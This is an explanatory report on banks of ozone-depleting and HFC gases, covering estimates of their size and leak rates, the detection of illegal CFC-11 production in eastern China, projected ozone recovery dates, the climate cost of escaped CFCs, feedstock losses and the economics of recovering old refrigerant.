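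The same referee thought the abstract was too strong for a paper with such large caveats. The team kept most of the wording and replied that total production had almost certainly exceeded what countries reported. The evidence supports that claim, but it supports the particular percentages less well because errors in lifetimes or in the mixing factor would change them.

The 2022 paper treats atmospheric lifetimes as known, even though the team had found in a 2021 study that some CFCs probably had shorter lifetimes than the values it used. As a result, the simulated concentration of CFC-11 falls more slowly after 1990 than the measured one. The fit is worse for CFC-115, whose simulated concentration keeps rising while the real one has been roughly constant since 2000. A third referee asked how much confidence the CFC-115 estimate deserved, and the team answered that the problem was unresolved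 but that the gas made up a small part of the bank.

Releases at the end of a product's life are harder to account for. The original model included them in the yearly release fraction. After two referees asked about these losses, the team tested a version in which each product is dismantled at a fixed age. This made the estimated CFC-11 bank in 2020 about 25 per cent larger, although a simple count would predict a smaller one. Adding the scrapyard losses had lowered the model's yearly leak rate from about 3 per cent to about 2, and slower leaks leave more gas in place. The larger bank then shrank faster.

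For CFC-12, the same change made the estimated bank much smaller from about 1990, but it also produced a dip in emissions that the air measurements do not show. The team took this as a sign that a single scrapping age is unrealistic. The results for HCFC-22 barely changed. The test addresses the question about the present bank better than it addresses the referee's other worry, that leak rates fitted to the past will be misleading when scrapping becomes the main source of emissions.

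The equipment data are old. The Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study, the industry programme that recorded how buyers used each gas, stopped publishing in the early 2000s, and its records divide each gas into at most four categories of use. The team assumed that the split among those categories has not changed since. That is a strong assumption for HCFC-22, which developing countries continued to produce for years afterwards.

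The model also has no figures for destroyed gas. Destroyed gas never reaches the air, so the model cannot directly distinguish it from gas still in equipment. It puts all halons in a single category, so it applies the same leak rate to a cylinder in an office and a sealed tank in a military reserve.

### Country estimates that include HFCs

Governments that want to collect gas need national figures, which a global model cannot provide. The Climate and Ozone Protection Alliance (COPA), a partnership that promotes the management of old refrigerants, published country-level estimates in 2025. Mercado and Brack's 2026 briefing for the Environmental Investigation Agency, *Evaluating Options for Sustainably Financed Action on ODS and HFC Banks*, presents them alongside two other global totals. All three estimates include HFCs, so they are not directly comparable with Lickley's results.

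| Estimate | Mass (million tonnes) | CO₂-equivalent (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| COPA, for 2022 | 7.68 | 13.4 |
| TEAP's medical and chemicals committee, for 2022 | About 6 | 16 |
| Environmental Investigation Agency and two partners, published 2022 | Not given | 24 |

COPA estimates a heavier bank than the TEAP committee does, but one with a smaller warming effect. Dividing the second column by the first gives an average warming potential of about 1,750 for COPA's bank and 2,670 for the committee's. The HFCs that countries have cut so far average around 1,800, about the same as HCFC-22, while CFC-11 and CFC-12 have far higher values. Unless the two groups used different warming values, the most likely explanation is that the committee thinks more CFC remains. The 2018 assessment and Lickley's team also disagreed about how much CFC remains.

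In COPA's figures, the bank in developed countries fell from 4.04 to 2.98 million tonnes between 2014 and 2022, while the bank in Article 5 countries grew from 3.54 to 4.70 million. Article 5 countries now hold about 61 per cent of the world total by mass, up from 47 per cent. The ozone-depleting part of the bank has been shrinking since about 2002, but the HFC part is still growing, and COPA expects it to peak near 2030.

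The country figures need more caution than the global ones. According to Mercado and Brack, COPA calculated them from countries' annual reports under the treaty. Those reports leave out gas inside traded equipment, so an uncorrected estimate will be too low for countries that import air conditioners already filled with gas.

A country can estimate its bank through a national inventory. OECC, a Japanese organisation that works on environmental cooperation, has adapted a method for this from GIZ, the German development agency. The method first uses United Nations trade statistics on a country's net equipment imports to estimate the gas that arrived inside machines. It then adds refrigerant imported in bulk, calculates the weight of gas in the equipment, divides the equipment by type of refrigerant, and calculates the bank. The method covers only the years since 1990, so it provides little information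 about older foam and chillers.

Estimates of how fast the worldwide bank is leaking are less reliable. Mercado and Brack write that COPA puts releases at about one megatonne (a million tonnes) of CO₂-equivalent a day, which they equate with 1.5 billion tonnes a year. But a million tonnes a day is only 365 million tonnes a year, so at least one of the two figures is wrong or measures something narrower.

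The annual figure is older than COPA's 2025 estimates, as it appears in *Financing the management of short-lived climate pollutants*, a SOAS University of London page about a project that ran from 2022 to 2023. GIZ's *ODS and HFC Banks publications* puts annual emissions above 1.5 billion tonnes. Irene Papst of the consultancy HEAT worked on the SOAS project and presented the COPA estimates at a 2025 workshop, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's programme (CCAC, 2025). The number may therefore have passed from the earlier work into descriptions of the later work.

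The annual and daily release figures can be checked against the leak rates in the bottom-up method. An annual release of 1.5 billion tonnes from a bank of 13.4 billion is about 11 per cent, close to the rate for serviced cooling systems. The daily figure implies 2.7 per cent a year, slower than the rate for CFC-11 foam. The annual figure is more plausible because HCFCs and HFCs are mainly refrigerants, though 11 per cent looks high for a bank that also includes foam and sealed refrigerators. If no new gas were added, half the bank would escape in about six years at 11 per cent and about 25 years at 2.7 per cent, so the rate affects how much time there is to collect the gas.

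## Telling old gas from new illegal production

Uncertainty about the size and leak rate of the bank also makes the treaty harder to police. CFC-11 from a 1975 roof panel is identical to CFC-11 that an illegal factory made last week, and the owner of the panel has broken no rule. Air measurements reveal only the total, so scientists look for illegal production by subtraction:

Unexplained emissions = total emissions − (release fraction × bank)

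Scientists can miss a violation if they overestimate the bank or its leak rate, and may suspect one that never happened if they underestimate either. These estimates mattered most in the 2010s, when emissions of CFC-11 rose after production had supposedly ended. CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls this episode the first known substantive violation of the treaty.

### The rise after 2012

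From 2002 to 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 in the air fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 it fell by only 1.0 a year. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) considered whether emissions had risen or changes in stratospheric winds had slowed the destruction of CFC-11 in the atmosphere.

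Several observations pointed to new emissions:

- The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50 per cent. Most emissions come from the north, and in computer simulations with constant emissions the difference did not grow.
- At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air samples that were high in CFC-11 also became high in HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Those two had risen and fallen together since 2009, but CFC-11 joined them only after 2012.
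- CFC-12 and CFC-113, which also break down in the stratosphere, showed no change as large or as lasting.

A simple model of the atmosphere gave average emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 for 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000. More detailed simulations using real weather records suggested that winds could account for up to half of the increase.

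### Why the bank was an unlikely source

The team started from an inventory that put the CFC-11 bank at 1.42 million tonnes in 2008, mostly in foam. Emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year were 3.8 per cent of that. At that rate of loss and with no new production, about 1.04 million tonnes would have remained in 2015, and emissions of 67,000 tonnes would have been 6.4 per cent of the bank. The share of the bank released each year would have had to rise by about two-thirds in seven years, which the team thought improbable.

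A large bank can explain high emissions, but emissions from a shrinking bank can rise only if its contents start to escape faster. Even if the 2008 bank was twice as big, the release fraction would still have had to rise by more than 40 per cent, from 1.9 to 2.7 per cent.

Demolition could release more old CFC-11, but Montzka's team expected these emissions to be small and to grow slowly. An increase from demolition should also have appeared first in the developed countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Factories can make CFC-11 by accident when they produce HCFC-22, but the team expected them to make little and capture most of it.

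In 2020, Lickley and colleagues used their Bayesian model to test whether banks could explain CFC-11 emissions. The model could reproduce emissions up to 2012 without any secret production, but not the later rise.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Most global monitoring stations are in remote places, where the air is well mixed. They are good for measuring the world total and poor for locating a source. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to China to catch plumes of polluted air. The method has three steps:

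1. Instruments record short spikes in concentration above the background level.
2. A weather model calculates where the air in each spike had been over the preceding days.
3. A statistical calculation finds the map of emissions that best reproduces all the spikes.

The team found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, because few other regions have stations close enough to the sources.

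The Environmental Investigation Agency and the New York Times had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and the authorities had closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*

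The inspections found much less than the air measurements implied. In 2018 officials seized 29.9 tonnes of illegal CFC-11 and 177.6 tonnes of ingredients, and found that 10 of 1,172 inspected companies in the foam supply chain had used the gas. The seized CFC-11 is less than 0.5 per cent of the yearly increase that Rigby's team calculated.

Carbon tetrachloride emissions are a separate clue to new production, because the gas is the raw material for CFC-11 and old CFC-11 foam does not release it. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, a study by the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel, estimated that eastern China emitted 6,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year in 2011–2012 and 10,000 in 2014–2017, after which emissions fell back. Other chemical processes also release the gas, and its global emissions did not closely follow those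 of CFC-11, so this clue supports the case for new production without proving it.

### The fall in 2019

*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) combined data from two independent monitoring networks and corrected for year-to-year changes in the winds. Global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the 2008–2012 average of 56,000. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres shrank, and at Mauna Loa CFC-11 no longer rose and fell with the other industrial gases. The fall came before the pandemic slowed the world economy in 2020.

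Emissions from eastern China were 10,000 tonnes a year lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017, about 60 per cent of the global decline. The speed of the fall is some of the best evidence that much of the extra gas was newly produced, because inspectors can close a factory in a week but cannot stop millions of wall panels from leaking.

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* that other researchers have overestimated illegal production. Earlier inventories assigned building foam a fixed life of 25, 50 or 75 years. Liu's team let the lifespans vary, so that buildings are demolished at different ages, and found that releases from the bank alone could have raised emissions between 2014 and 2018. They also note that some developed regions had higher CFC-11 emissions after the phase-out with no sign of new production.

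Their objection casts more doubt on the amount of illegal production than on whether there was any. The team's middle scenario still includes 25,000 tonnes of unreported production a year. Their model varies lifespans and leak rates during use, but keeps the share of gas released at demolition fixed because the data are too poor to give a range. That share largely determines how much CFC-11 a wave of demolition would release. Demolition also does not easily explain why the Mauna Loa pattern appeared after 2012 and disappeared in 2019.

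The Scientific Assessment Panel concluded that the old bank was unlikely to have caused the rise, but could not say exactly how much illegal gas had escaped. It estimated between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes for 2012 to 2019. The low figure assumes that emissions would otherwise have continued their trend from 2002 to 2012, and the high one uses an inventory in which emissions from the bank fall much faster. For 2019 alone, the panel estimated that emissions were 1,000 to 50,000 tonnes higher than the old bank should have released, so illegal production might have almost stopped by then, or emissions from it might still have been large.

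### How illegal gas joins the bank

The treaty's technical advisers think manufacturers most likely used the new CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Lickley's 2020 paper estimates that about 20 per cent of this CFC-11 escaped at once and the rest stayed in the foam, which left the bank about 140,000 tonnes larger than it would otherwise have been. At that rate, 13,000 tonnes of extra emissions would mean about 65,000 tonnes of production.

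Other estimates of the amount added to the bank are mostly higher. Montzka's 2021 paper assumes that 4 to 10 per cent of the gas escapes during production and another 17 to 50 per cent during foam-making, depending on the type of foam. This implies that 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes were produced each year from 2013 to 2018, and that 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes were added to the bank. The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment gives a range of 146,000 to 1.32 million tonnes, according to *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024), an essay on reforming the treaty.

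At the 3.7 per cent leak rate for CFC-11 foam in Lickley's later work, an extra 140,000 tonnes would release about 5,000 tonnes in its first year, and smaller amounts for decades. These leaks do not break the treaty, although making the gas did. The new foam also complicates future investigations, because scientists will have to subtract the bank's leaks from total emissions, and the size of the bank is now even less certain.

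### The dispute over CFC-12

Plants that make CFC-11 usually make CFC-12 as well, so illegal production of one raises suspicion about the other. In Lickley's 2020 model, CFC-12 emissions were broadly consistent with leaks from old equipment, but *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) found signs of new emissions. The table gives the 2021 paper's estimates for 2014–2016 in thousands of tonnes (gigagrams) a year, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The columns do not subtract exactly because each figure is the middle of its own range.

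| Gas | Total emissions | From the bank | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 77.6 | 54.4 | 23.2 (13.7 to 35.8) |
| CFC-12 | 59.3 | 42.7 | 18.3 (−2.3 to 36.8) |
| CFC-113 | 8.6 | 0.7 | 7.8 (4.6 to 10.4) |

The CFC-11 figure is larger than Montzka's 13,000 tonnes partly because Montzka's team calculated the rise above the earlier level of emissions, while Lickley's team calculated the excess over leaks from the bank, which were shrinking.

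The main change from the 2020 model was to estimate how long each gas lasts in the atmosphere instead of assuming it. The team estimated 84.7 years for CFC-12, compared with a recommended value of 102. If the air holds 10 million tonnes of a gas, about 98,000 tonnes break down each year with a lifetime of 102 years, and about 118,000 with a lifetime of 84.7. With the shorter lifetime, emissions must be about 20,000 tonnes a year higher to produce the same concentrations, roughly the size of the unexplained CFC-12 emissions.

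The team estimated the three lifetimes together because atmospheric models that give one of these gases a short lifetime tend to give the others short lifetimes too. Without this link, the estimated lifetime of CFC-12 was still well below the models' average, but the amount of unexplained CFC-11 shrank, so the short CFC-12 lifetime is the more robust result.

The evidence for new CFC-12 is still weaker than for CFC-11. The interval for CFC-12 includes zero, so the bank could account for all of it. The team found a clear increase of 18,000 tonnes a year (11,800 to 22,700) in unexplained CFC-12 between 2002–2012 and 2014–2016, but this assumes that the bank's release fraction stayed constant after 2010.

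The trend in CFC-12 emissions gives some support to the 2021 result. According to the Scientific Assessment Panel, emissions fell by about 12 per cent a year from 2000 to 2009 but by only about 5 per cent a year from 2010 to 2017. They then dropped by 38 per cent between 2018 and 2019. Emissions from a bank leaking at a constant rate would not change this way. Some illegal CFC-12 production is likely, but the amount is very uncertain.

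Unexplained emissions can also come from legal uses. The Protocol still allows factories to use CFC-113 as a raw material, and they reported using about 131,000 tonnes in 2014. At the expected leak rate of 0.5 per cent, that would release about 700 tonnes, roughly a tenth of the 2020 paper's estimate of CFC-113 emissions. Higher leak rates could account for the rest without anyone breaking a production limit.

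### Records and monitoring

Better equipment records would narrow the range of emissions that scientists can attribute to the bank. With demolition records and an inventory of foam and chillers by age and location, they could test Liu's argument directly. Destruction records would also help. If a model still counts destroyed gas in the bank, scientists will attribute too much of the measured emissions to leaks and may miss new production.

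Neither kind of record would reveal a secret factory, but a monitoring station downwind might. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, point out that the treaty relies on countries to report their own violations, while scientists and individual governments monitor the air unofficially. They want the parties to write regular monitoring into the treaty. Monitoring did detect the CFC-11 rise that began in 2013, but the rise became public only in 2018.

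In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used data from three Chinese stations to show that the country's CFC-12 emissions fell from 12,700 tonnes in 2016 to 3,600 in 2024. No one has traced the other 77 per cent of global CFC-12 emissions in 2024 to particular countries.

The same problem has arisen with HCFC-141b, which foam makers adopted to replace CFC-11. Its global emissions rose between 2017 and 2021 although reported production fell, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. The cause could be unreported production or old appliances reaching the scrapyard. Regions with adequate monitoring accounted for only about 30 per cent of emissions in 2020, so the source could not be located.

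At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties discussed new monitoring stations in underrepresented regions, particularly in the Global South. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on matters such as operating arrangements for potential host countries, and adopted no decision. They also failed to agree on measures to improve licensing and data reporting and to combat illegal trade, and will discuss these measures again in 2027.

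## What the escaping gas has cost

An owner whose chiller leaks CFCs breaks no treaty rule, but the gas delays the recovery of the ozone layer and warms the climate just as gas from an illegal factory does. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020) calculated that CFCs released between 2000 and 2020 had the same warming effect as about 25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They also projected that chlorine and bromine over Antarctica would return to safe levels in 2080, compared with 2067 if the whole CFC bank had been destroyed in 2000. Nobody could have collected all that gas, so the avoidable damage is much smaller.

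### How scientists date the recovery

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to recovery because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. At its worst, it lacked 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually large polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica, trapped more cold air (NOAA, 2026). The amount of chlorine overhead had barely changed. Paul Newman, longtime leader of NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (roughly 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their 2000 peak.

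Scientists therefore date recovery by equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC), an estimate of how much chlorine and bromine is available to destroy ozone in a given part of the stratosphere. They calculate it from measurements of air near the ground:

EESC = Σ (concentration × chlorine atoms × share released) + 60 × Σ (concentration × bromine atoms × share released)

The first sum covers gases that contain chlorine, and the second covers gases that contain bromine. The second is multiplied by 60 because bromine destroys ozone more effectively. The "share released" is the fraction of a gas's molecules that have broken apart by the time the air reaches that part of the stratosphere. Suppose the air contains 100 parts per trillion of CFC-12, which has two chlorine atoms, and half the molecules have broken apart. The CFC-12 then contributes 100 × 2 × 0.5 = 100 parts per trillion. At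 the same release share, 1 part per trillion of halon 1301, which has one bromine atom, contributes 60 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 30 parts per trillion.

Lickley's team assumed that air takes an average of 5.5 years to get from the ground to the polar stratosphere, so a leak in 2026 would affect Antarctic EESC from about 2031.

The usual benchmark for recovery is the 1980 level of ozone-depleting substances, from before the ozone hole appeared. By 2025, their level in the Antarctic stratosphere had fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to that benchmark, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

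Ozone can recover before equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) does, because rising carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and changes its air circulation, and both effects tend to increase ozone. Estimates of recovery therefore vary with the region and with what scientists measure.

| What returns to its 1980 level | Region | Projected year |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Average from 60°N to 60°S | About 2040 |
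| Ozone | Arctic | About 2045 |
| Ozone | Antarctic | About 2066 |
| EESC | Mid-latitudes | About 2066 |
| EESC | Antarctic | 2076 |

The last date comes from the 2018 scientific assessment, and the others come from the 2022 one. Antarctic ozone and mid-latitude EESC share a date by coincidence. The 2026 assessment will supersede these projections.

### Three dates for the Antarctic

Lickley's team ran their model forward under three assumptions about the CFC bank. In the first, nobody collects any gas, and the bank keeps leaking at its 2016 rate. In the second, the entire bank is destroyed in 2020, and no CFCs escape afterwards. In the third, this happens in 2000 instead. For all other gases, the team used the concentrations projected in the 2018 assessment.

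| Scenario | Antarctic EESC returns to its 1980 level | CFC emissions, 2000–2100 (billion tonnes CO₂-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank left alone | 2080 | 34 |
| Bank destroyed in 2020 | 2074 | 25 |
| Bank destroyed in 2000 | 2067 | 0 |

Leaving the bank in place until 2020 delayed ozone recovery by seven years, and leaving it there after 2020 adds another six. The first recovery date is four years later than in the 2018 assessment because the team estimated larger banks. The scenarios exclude the illegal CFC-11 production of the 2010s, which would delay recovery by about another year if it stopped in 2019.

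The bank matters more now than it did in 2000 because the gains from methyl chloroform are over and further recovery depends increasingly on CFCs. Most of the fall in EESC since its peak came from methyl chloroform, a solvent that lasts only about five years in the air, so its concentration fell quickly once production ended. CFC concentrations have fallen only slightly, and rising HCFCs have offset part of that fall.

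A delay of several years corresponds to a fairly small amount of chlorine. If the last two-thirds of the Antarctic excess takes until 2080 to disappear, equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) will fall by about 1.2 per cent of its peak excess each year, so a six-year delay represents about 7 per cent of that excess. For comparison, uncontrolled emissions would have roughly doubled harmful UV-B radiation at the ground by mid-century, according to NOAA's *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*.

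The 2022 assessment also calculated the effect of stopping all emissions of ozone-depleting substances in 2023, including those from new production, chemical plants and banks. Mid-latitude EESC would return to its 1980 level about a decade earlier than the projected date of 2066.

Ending emissions from feedstock, the ozone-depleting gas that chemical plants use as raw material, would gain almost four years of that decade. Ending the permitted use of methyl bromide to fumigate traded goods would gain two. If these gains simply add up, about four years are left for banks and the remaining legal production together, fewer than the six years Lickley's team calculated for CFC banks alone. The two results cover different regions and start from different bank estimates, but the gap is a reason to treat six years as a high figure.

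The assessment also supports Lickley's view that earlier forecasters underestimated the bank. Measured EESC is higher than scientists projected in 2007, mainly because banks and chemical plants have emitted more than the projection assumed.

### The warming

Emissions in the two decades before 2020 did more climate damage than the remaining CFC bank is expected to do in the following 80 years. Most of the earlier damage came from a different gas.

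| Gas | Where most of the remaining gas is | Released 2000–2020 (billion tonnes CO₂-equivalent) | Still to come in 2020 (billion tonnes CO₂-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Cooling equipment | 19 | 3 |
| CFC-11 | Insulating foam | 6 | 6 |
| CFC-113 | Little left in banks | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| **Total** | | **25** | **9** |

CFC-12 caused about three-quarters of the warming effect up to 2020. It leaks quickly and has a higher warming potential than CFC-11. It was also easier to collect, because it was mostly in machines that technicians could drain, but it has largely escaped. CFC-11, which is mostly in foam, accounts for about two-thirds of the warming effect still to come.

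CFC-11 makes up an even larger share of the emissions still to come, measured by ozone depletion potential. Lickley's figures imply that about 1.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 0.3 million tonnes of CFC-12 were left to escape after 2020. Both gases have an ozone depletion potential of 1, so CFC-11 accounts for about four-fifths of the potential ozone damage from the two.

The 25 billion tonnes is equivalent to about eight months of the world's current carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. Lickley's team also compared it with the European Union's planned emission cuts under its Paris Agreement pledge, which came to about 7 billion tonnes in total by 2030, relative to 2019, and with the roughly 53 billion tonnes that the Kigali Amendment's limits on HFCs should avoid between 2020 and 2050.

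The estimate for 2000–2020 is more certain than the one for later years because the team could check most of it against air measurements through 2016. It may still be slightly high, since emissions inferred from air measurements were at the low end of the model's range from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. The 9 billion tonnes estimated for later years depends on the size of the bank, which is much less certain. At the leak rates Lickley's team later used for foam and serviced cooling systems, about a quarter of the 9 billion tonnes will have escaped by the end of 2026.

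### How much of the loss was avoidable

Lickley's team called the 2000 scenario an idealised "opportunity lost". Governments would have had to recover the CFCs from every refrigerator, car air conditioner, chiller and foam-insulated wall in the world within a year. The scenario also assumes that no CFCs escaped after 2000, although factories could legally make them for developing countries until 2010. The 25 billion tonnes therefore includes some gas made after 2000, for which the team gives no separate figure.

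Much of the remaining difference between the scenario and what governments could have done comes from the gas in foam, little of which was reachable. Leaving out all the CFC-11 and CFC-113 reduces the 25 billion tonnes to about 19 billion. This excludes slightly too much, because some CFC-11 was in large chillers and recycling plants can collect gas from refrigerator foam. Lickley's team also suggests burying old foam carefully in landfills instead of shredding it, since soil can break down some of the gas.

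Even where crews could have removed the foam, early removal might not have helped the climate. Insulation reduces the fuel needed for heating and cooling, so stripping it out early wastes energy unless something equally good replaces it. The team recommends comparing the full life-cycle effects before destroying foam that is still in use. But foam left in place until demolition keeps leaking. Replacing cooling equipment early, however, often saves energy, because new chillers generally use less electricity than CFC models.

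The low early estimates of the bank made the opportunity to collect the gas harder to see. An official who relied on the top-down estimates of the early 2000s could reasonably have concluded that a collection programme would come too late. That conclusion became much harder to defend in 2005, when the bottom-up inventory showed far larger banks. At a leak rate of 9.5 per cent a year, about 61 per cent of the CFC-12 in serviced cooling systems in 2000 was still there in 2005.

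A rough calculation can show how much a realistic programme might have saved. Suppose owners kept their machines until they wore out, and scrapped them at an even rate over the ten years after 2000. With leaks of 9.5 per cent a year and no refills, about 63 per cent of the original gas would still have been in the machines when they were scrapped. The table applies two recovery rates to that amount, assuming the recovered gas was destroyed.

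| Step | Billion tonnes CO₂-equivalent |
|---|---|
| All CFC emissions, 2000–2020 | 25 |
| CFC-12 only | 19 |
| CFC-12 saved if technicians recover 80% at scrapping | About 10 |
| CFC-12 saved if technicians recover 40% at scrapping | About 5 |

On these assumptions, governments could have prevented between a fifth and two-fifths of the warming effect. The calculation assumes that all CFC-12 was in serviced cooling systems in 2000. But some was made later and would have been in newer machines, many in countries with few trained technicians, so the lower figure is more realistic for that part. Stricter leak repair would have prevented more. Even a loss of 5 billion tonnes is close to the total cuts in the EU's pledge.

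The avoidable delay to ozone recovery is smaller. The CFC-12 in the last two rows amounts to between 15 and 30 per cent of the CFCs released from 2000 to 2020, measured by ozone depletion potential. If the delay is proportional to the tonnage, collecting more of the old refrigerant would have saved one or two of the seven years. Its effect on the climate was therefore a stronger reason to collect it than its effect on ozone, even though the treaty's purpose was to protect ozone.

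Lickley's scenarios leave out halons and HCFCs, which account for much of the bank's potential ozone damage and warming, so they underestimate the total harm. According to the 2022 assessment, CFCs and HCFCs together still warm the climate about as much each year as current HFC emissions do.

### Feedstock, the other exclusion

The parties also left feedstock out of the treaty's limits because they assumed little of it would escape. In the 1990s the treaty's technical panel estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5 per cent of it. The panel expected total emissions to fall by 2000 because CFC production, a major user of carbon tetrachloride, one of the main feedstocks, was about to end.

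Both assumptions proved wrong, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*. They put typical losses at 3.6 per cent of production:

- 2.5 per cent escapes while factories make the feedstock
- 0.5 per cent escapes during distribution
- 0.6 per cent escapes while factories turn it into the final product.

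The leak rate used for carbon tetrachloride is 4.3 per cent. Atmospheric measurements support the higher rates. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride stayed at several tens of thousands of tonnes a year after 2010, more than leaks of 0.5 per cent, by-product releases and old waste sites could explain.

Feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Chemical companies now use ozone-depleting substances to make plastics for products such as electric car batteries, as well as HFCs and the newer refrigerants that are replacing them. Plants also lose 7.2 times the 0.5 per cent originally assumed, so emissions are about 19 times what they would have been at that loss rate if use had stayed at its 2000 level.

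Reimann and colleagues projected the effect on mid-latitude EESC, which must fall to 1,071 parts per trillion to reach its 1980 level.

| Feedstock losses from 2024 | EESC returns to its 1980 level | Total emissions in 2050 (thousand tonnes CFC-11-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Current rates, typically 3.6% | 2073 (range 2072–2077) | 63 (range 55–75) |
| 0.5% | 2066 | 30 |
| None | 2065 | 15 |

The current loss rate delays mid-latitude recovery by about 7 years (range 6 to 11) compared with the rate the technical panel originally assumed. The 2022 assessment, which included feedstock emissions as estimated at the time, projected that mid-latitude EESC would recover in 2066. Reimann's team reaches that date only if losses fall to 0.5 per cent, so the official date may be several years too early.

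These projections depend on demand that is hard to predict. The team assumed, for example, that carbon tetrachloride production would grow by 4 per cent a year until 2034 and then level off. The loss rate for halon 1301, which factories still make as a raw material for drugs and the insecticide fipronil, is also in dispute. The team used 3.6 per cent, but other work has suggested 26 per cent, a rate that would add 11,000 tonnes of CFC-11-equivalent to emissions in 2050.

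Without feedstock losses, 15,000 tonnes would still escape in 2050, from banks and other old sources. Feedstock losses at current rates would add about 48,000 tonnes, more than three times as much. These losses continue for as long as factories use the gases, whereas banks shrink as they leak.

Feedstock losses are also easier to detect and control. The treaty requires countries to report their feedstock production and use, so scientists can compare those reports with the amount in the air. No such reports exist for gas in equipment. Governments can also inspect chemical plants far more easily than millions of refrigerators. Reimann's team found that cutting carbon tetrachloride losses would do the most to shorten the delay. At their November 2025 meeting, the parties postponed a decision on feedstocks, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

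## Recovering and destroying the gas, and who pays

Even Australia, Japan and the European Union, which have long-established programmes, collect only 20 to 30 per cent of the refrigerant in equipment that reaches the end of its life, according to Mercado and Brack's 2026 briefing for the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA). Much of the rest escapes because scrap dealers cut the pipes, owners abandon their machines or technicians vent the gas.

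### How much gas is within reach

The reachable bank is the gas worth the cost of collecting. It includes the gas in a supermarket's refrigeration system, because the system may hold 10 to 100 kilograms, is in a town and is serviced by a professional. An air conditioner in a remote village may hold one kilogram, and collecting it can cost more than the gas is worth.

What counts as a reasonable cost depends on who is paying, so estimates of the reachable amount differ widely. The figures below include HFCs.

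| What the estimate covers | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Gas in cooling equipment and foam that owners take out of service (a TEAP committee) | 250,000–400,000 |
| Gas accessible for destruction, 2024–2030 (a TEAP task force, 2024) | 225,000 |
| Gas that programmes could realistically recover (Mercado and Brack) | 37,500–100,000 |

Mercado and Brack applied a recovery rate of 15 to 25 per cent to the amount leaving service. The task force's figure implies a recovery rate of at least 56 per cent, about twice what the best national refrigerant programmes achieve. Even 15 to 25 per cent is ambitious as a world average, because 60 to 80 per cent of technicians in developing countries are uncertified.

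### From an old machine to the furnace

If an air conditioner in a large city started with a kilogram of HCFC-22, the amount left at the end of its life depends first on whether anyone repaired its leaks. American supermarkets lose an average of 25 per cent of their refrigerant a year, while those that follow best practice lose less than 10 per cent. Without refills, a system leaking at 25 per cent a year would have 24 per cent of its gas left after five years, compared with 59 per cent for one leaking at 10 per cent. Unlike the later steps, leak repair also saves the owner money on refrigerant and electricity.

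A technician then has to reach the machine before a scrap dealer does and pump the refrigerant into a cylinder. This often fails because nobody pays for the technician's time. Informal collectors want the metal, and cutting a pipe is quicker than draining the refrigerant. Mixing two refrigerants in one cylinder also makes both much harder to reuse.

The cylinder then goes to a wholesaler or collection centre, and from there to a plant. Mercado and Brack estimate that collection and transport cost $10 to $15 a kilogram. Small amounts may wait in storage for years, and a technician whose cylinders are all full has nowhere to put the gas from the next machine. Many countries class recovered refrigerant as hazardous waste, so moving it requires special permits. As with halon, exporting it can require consent under the Basel Convention from the importing country and every country it passes through.

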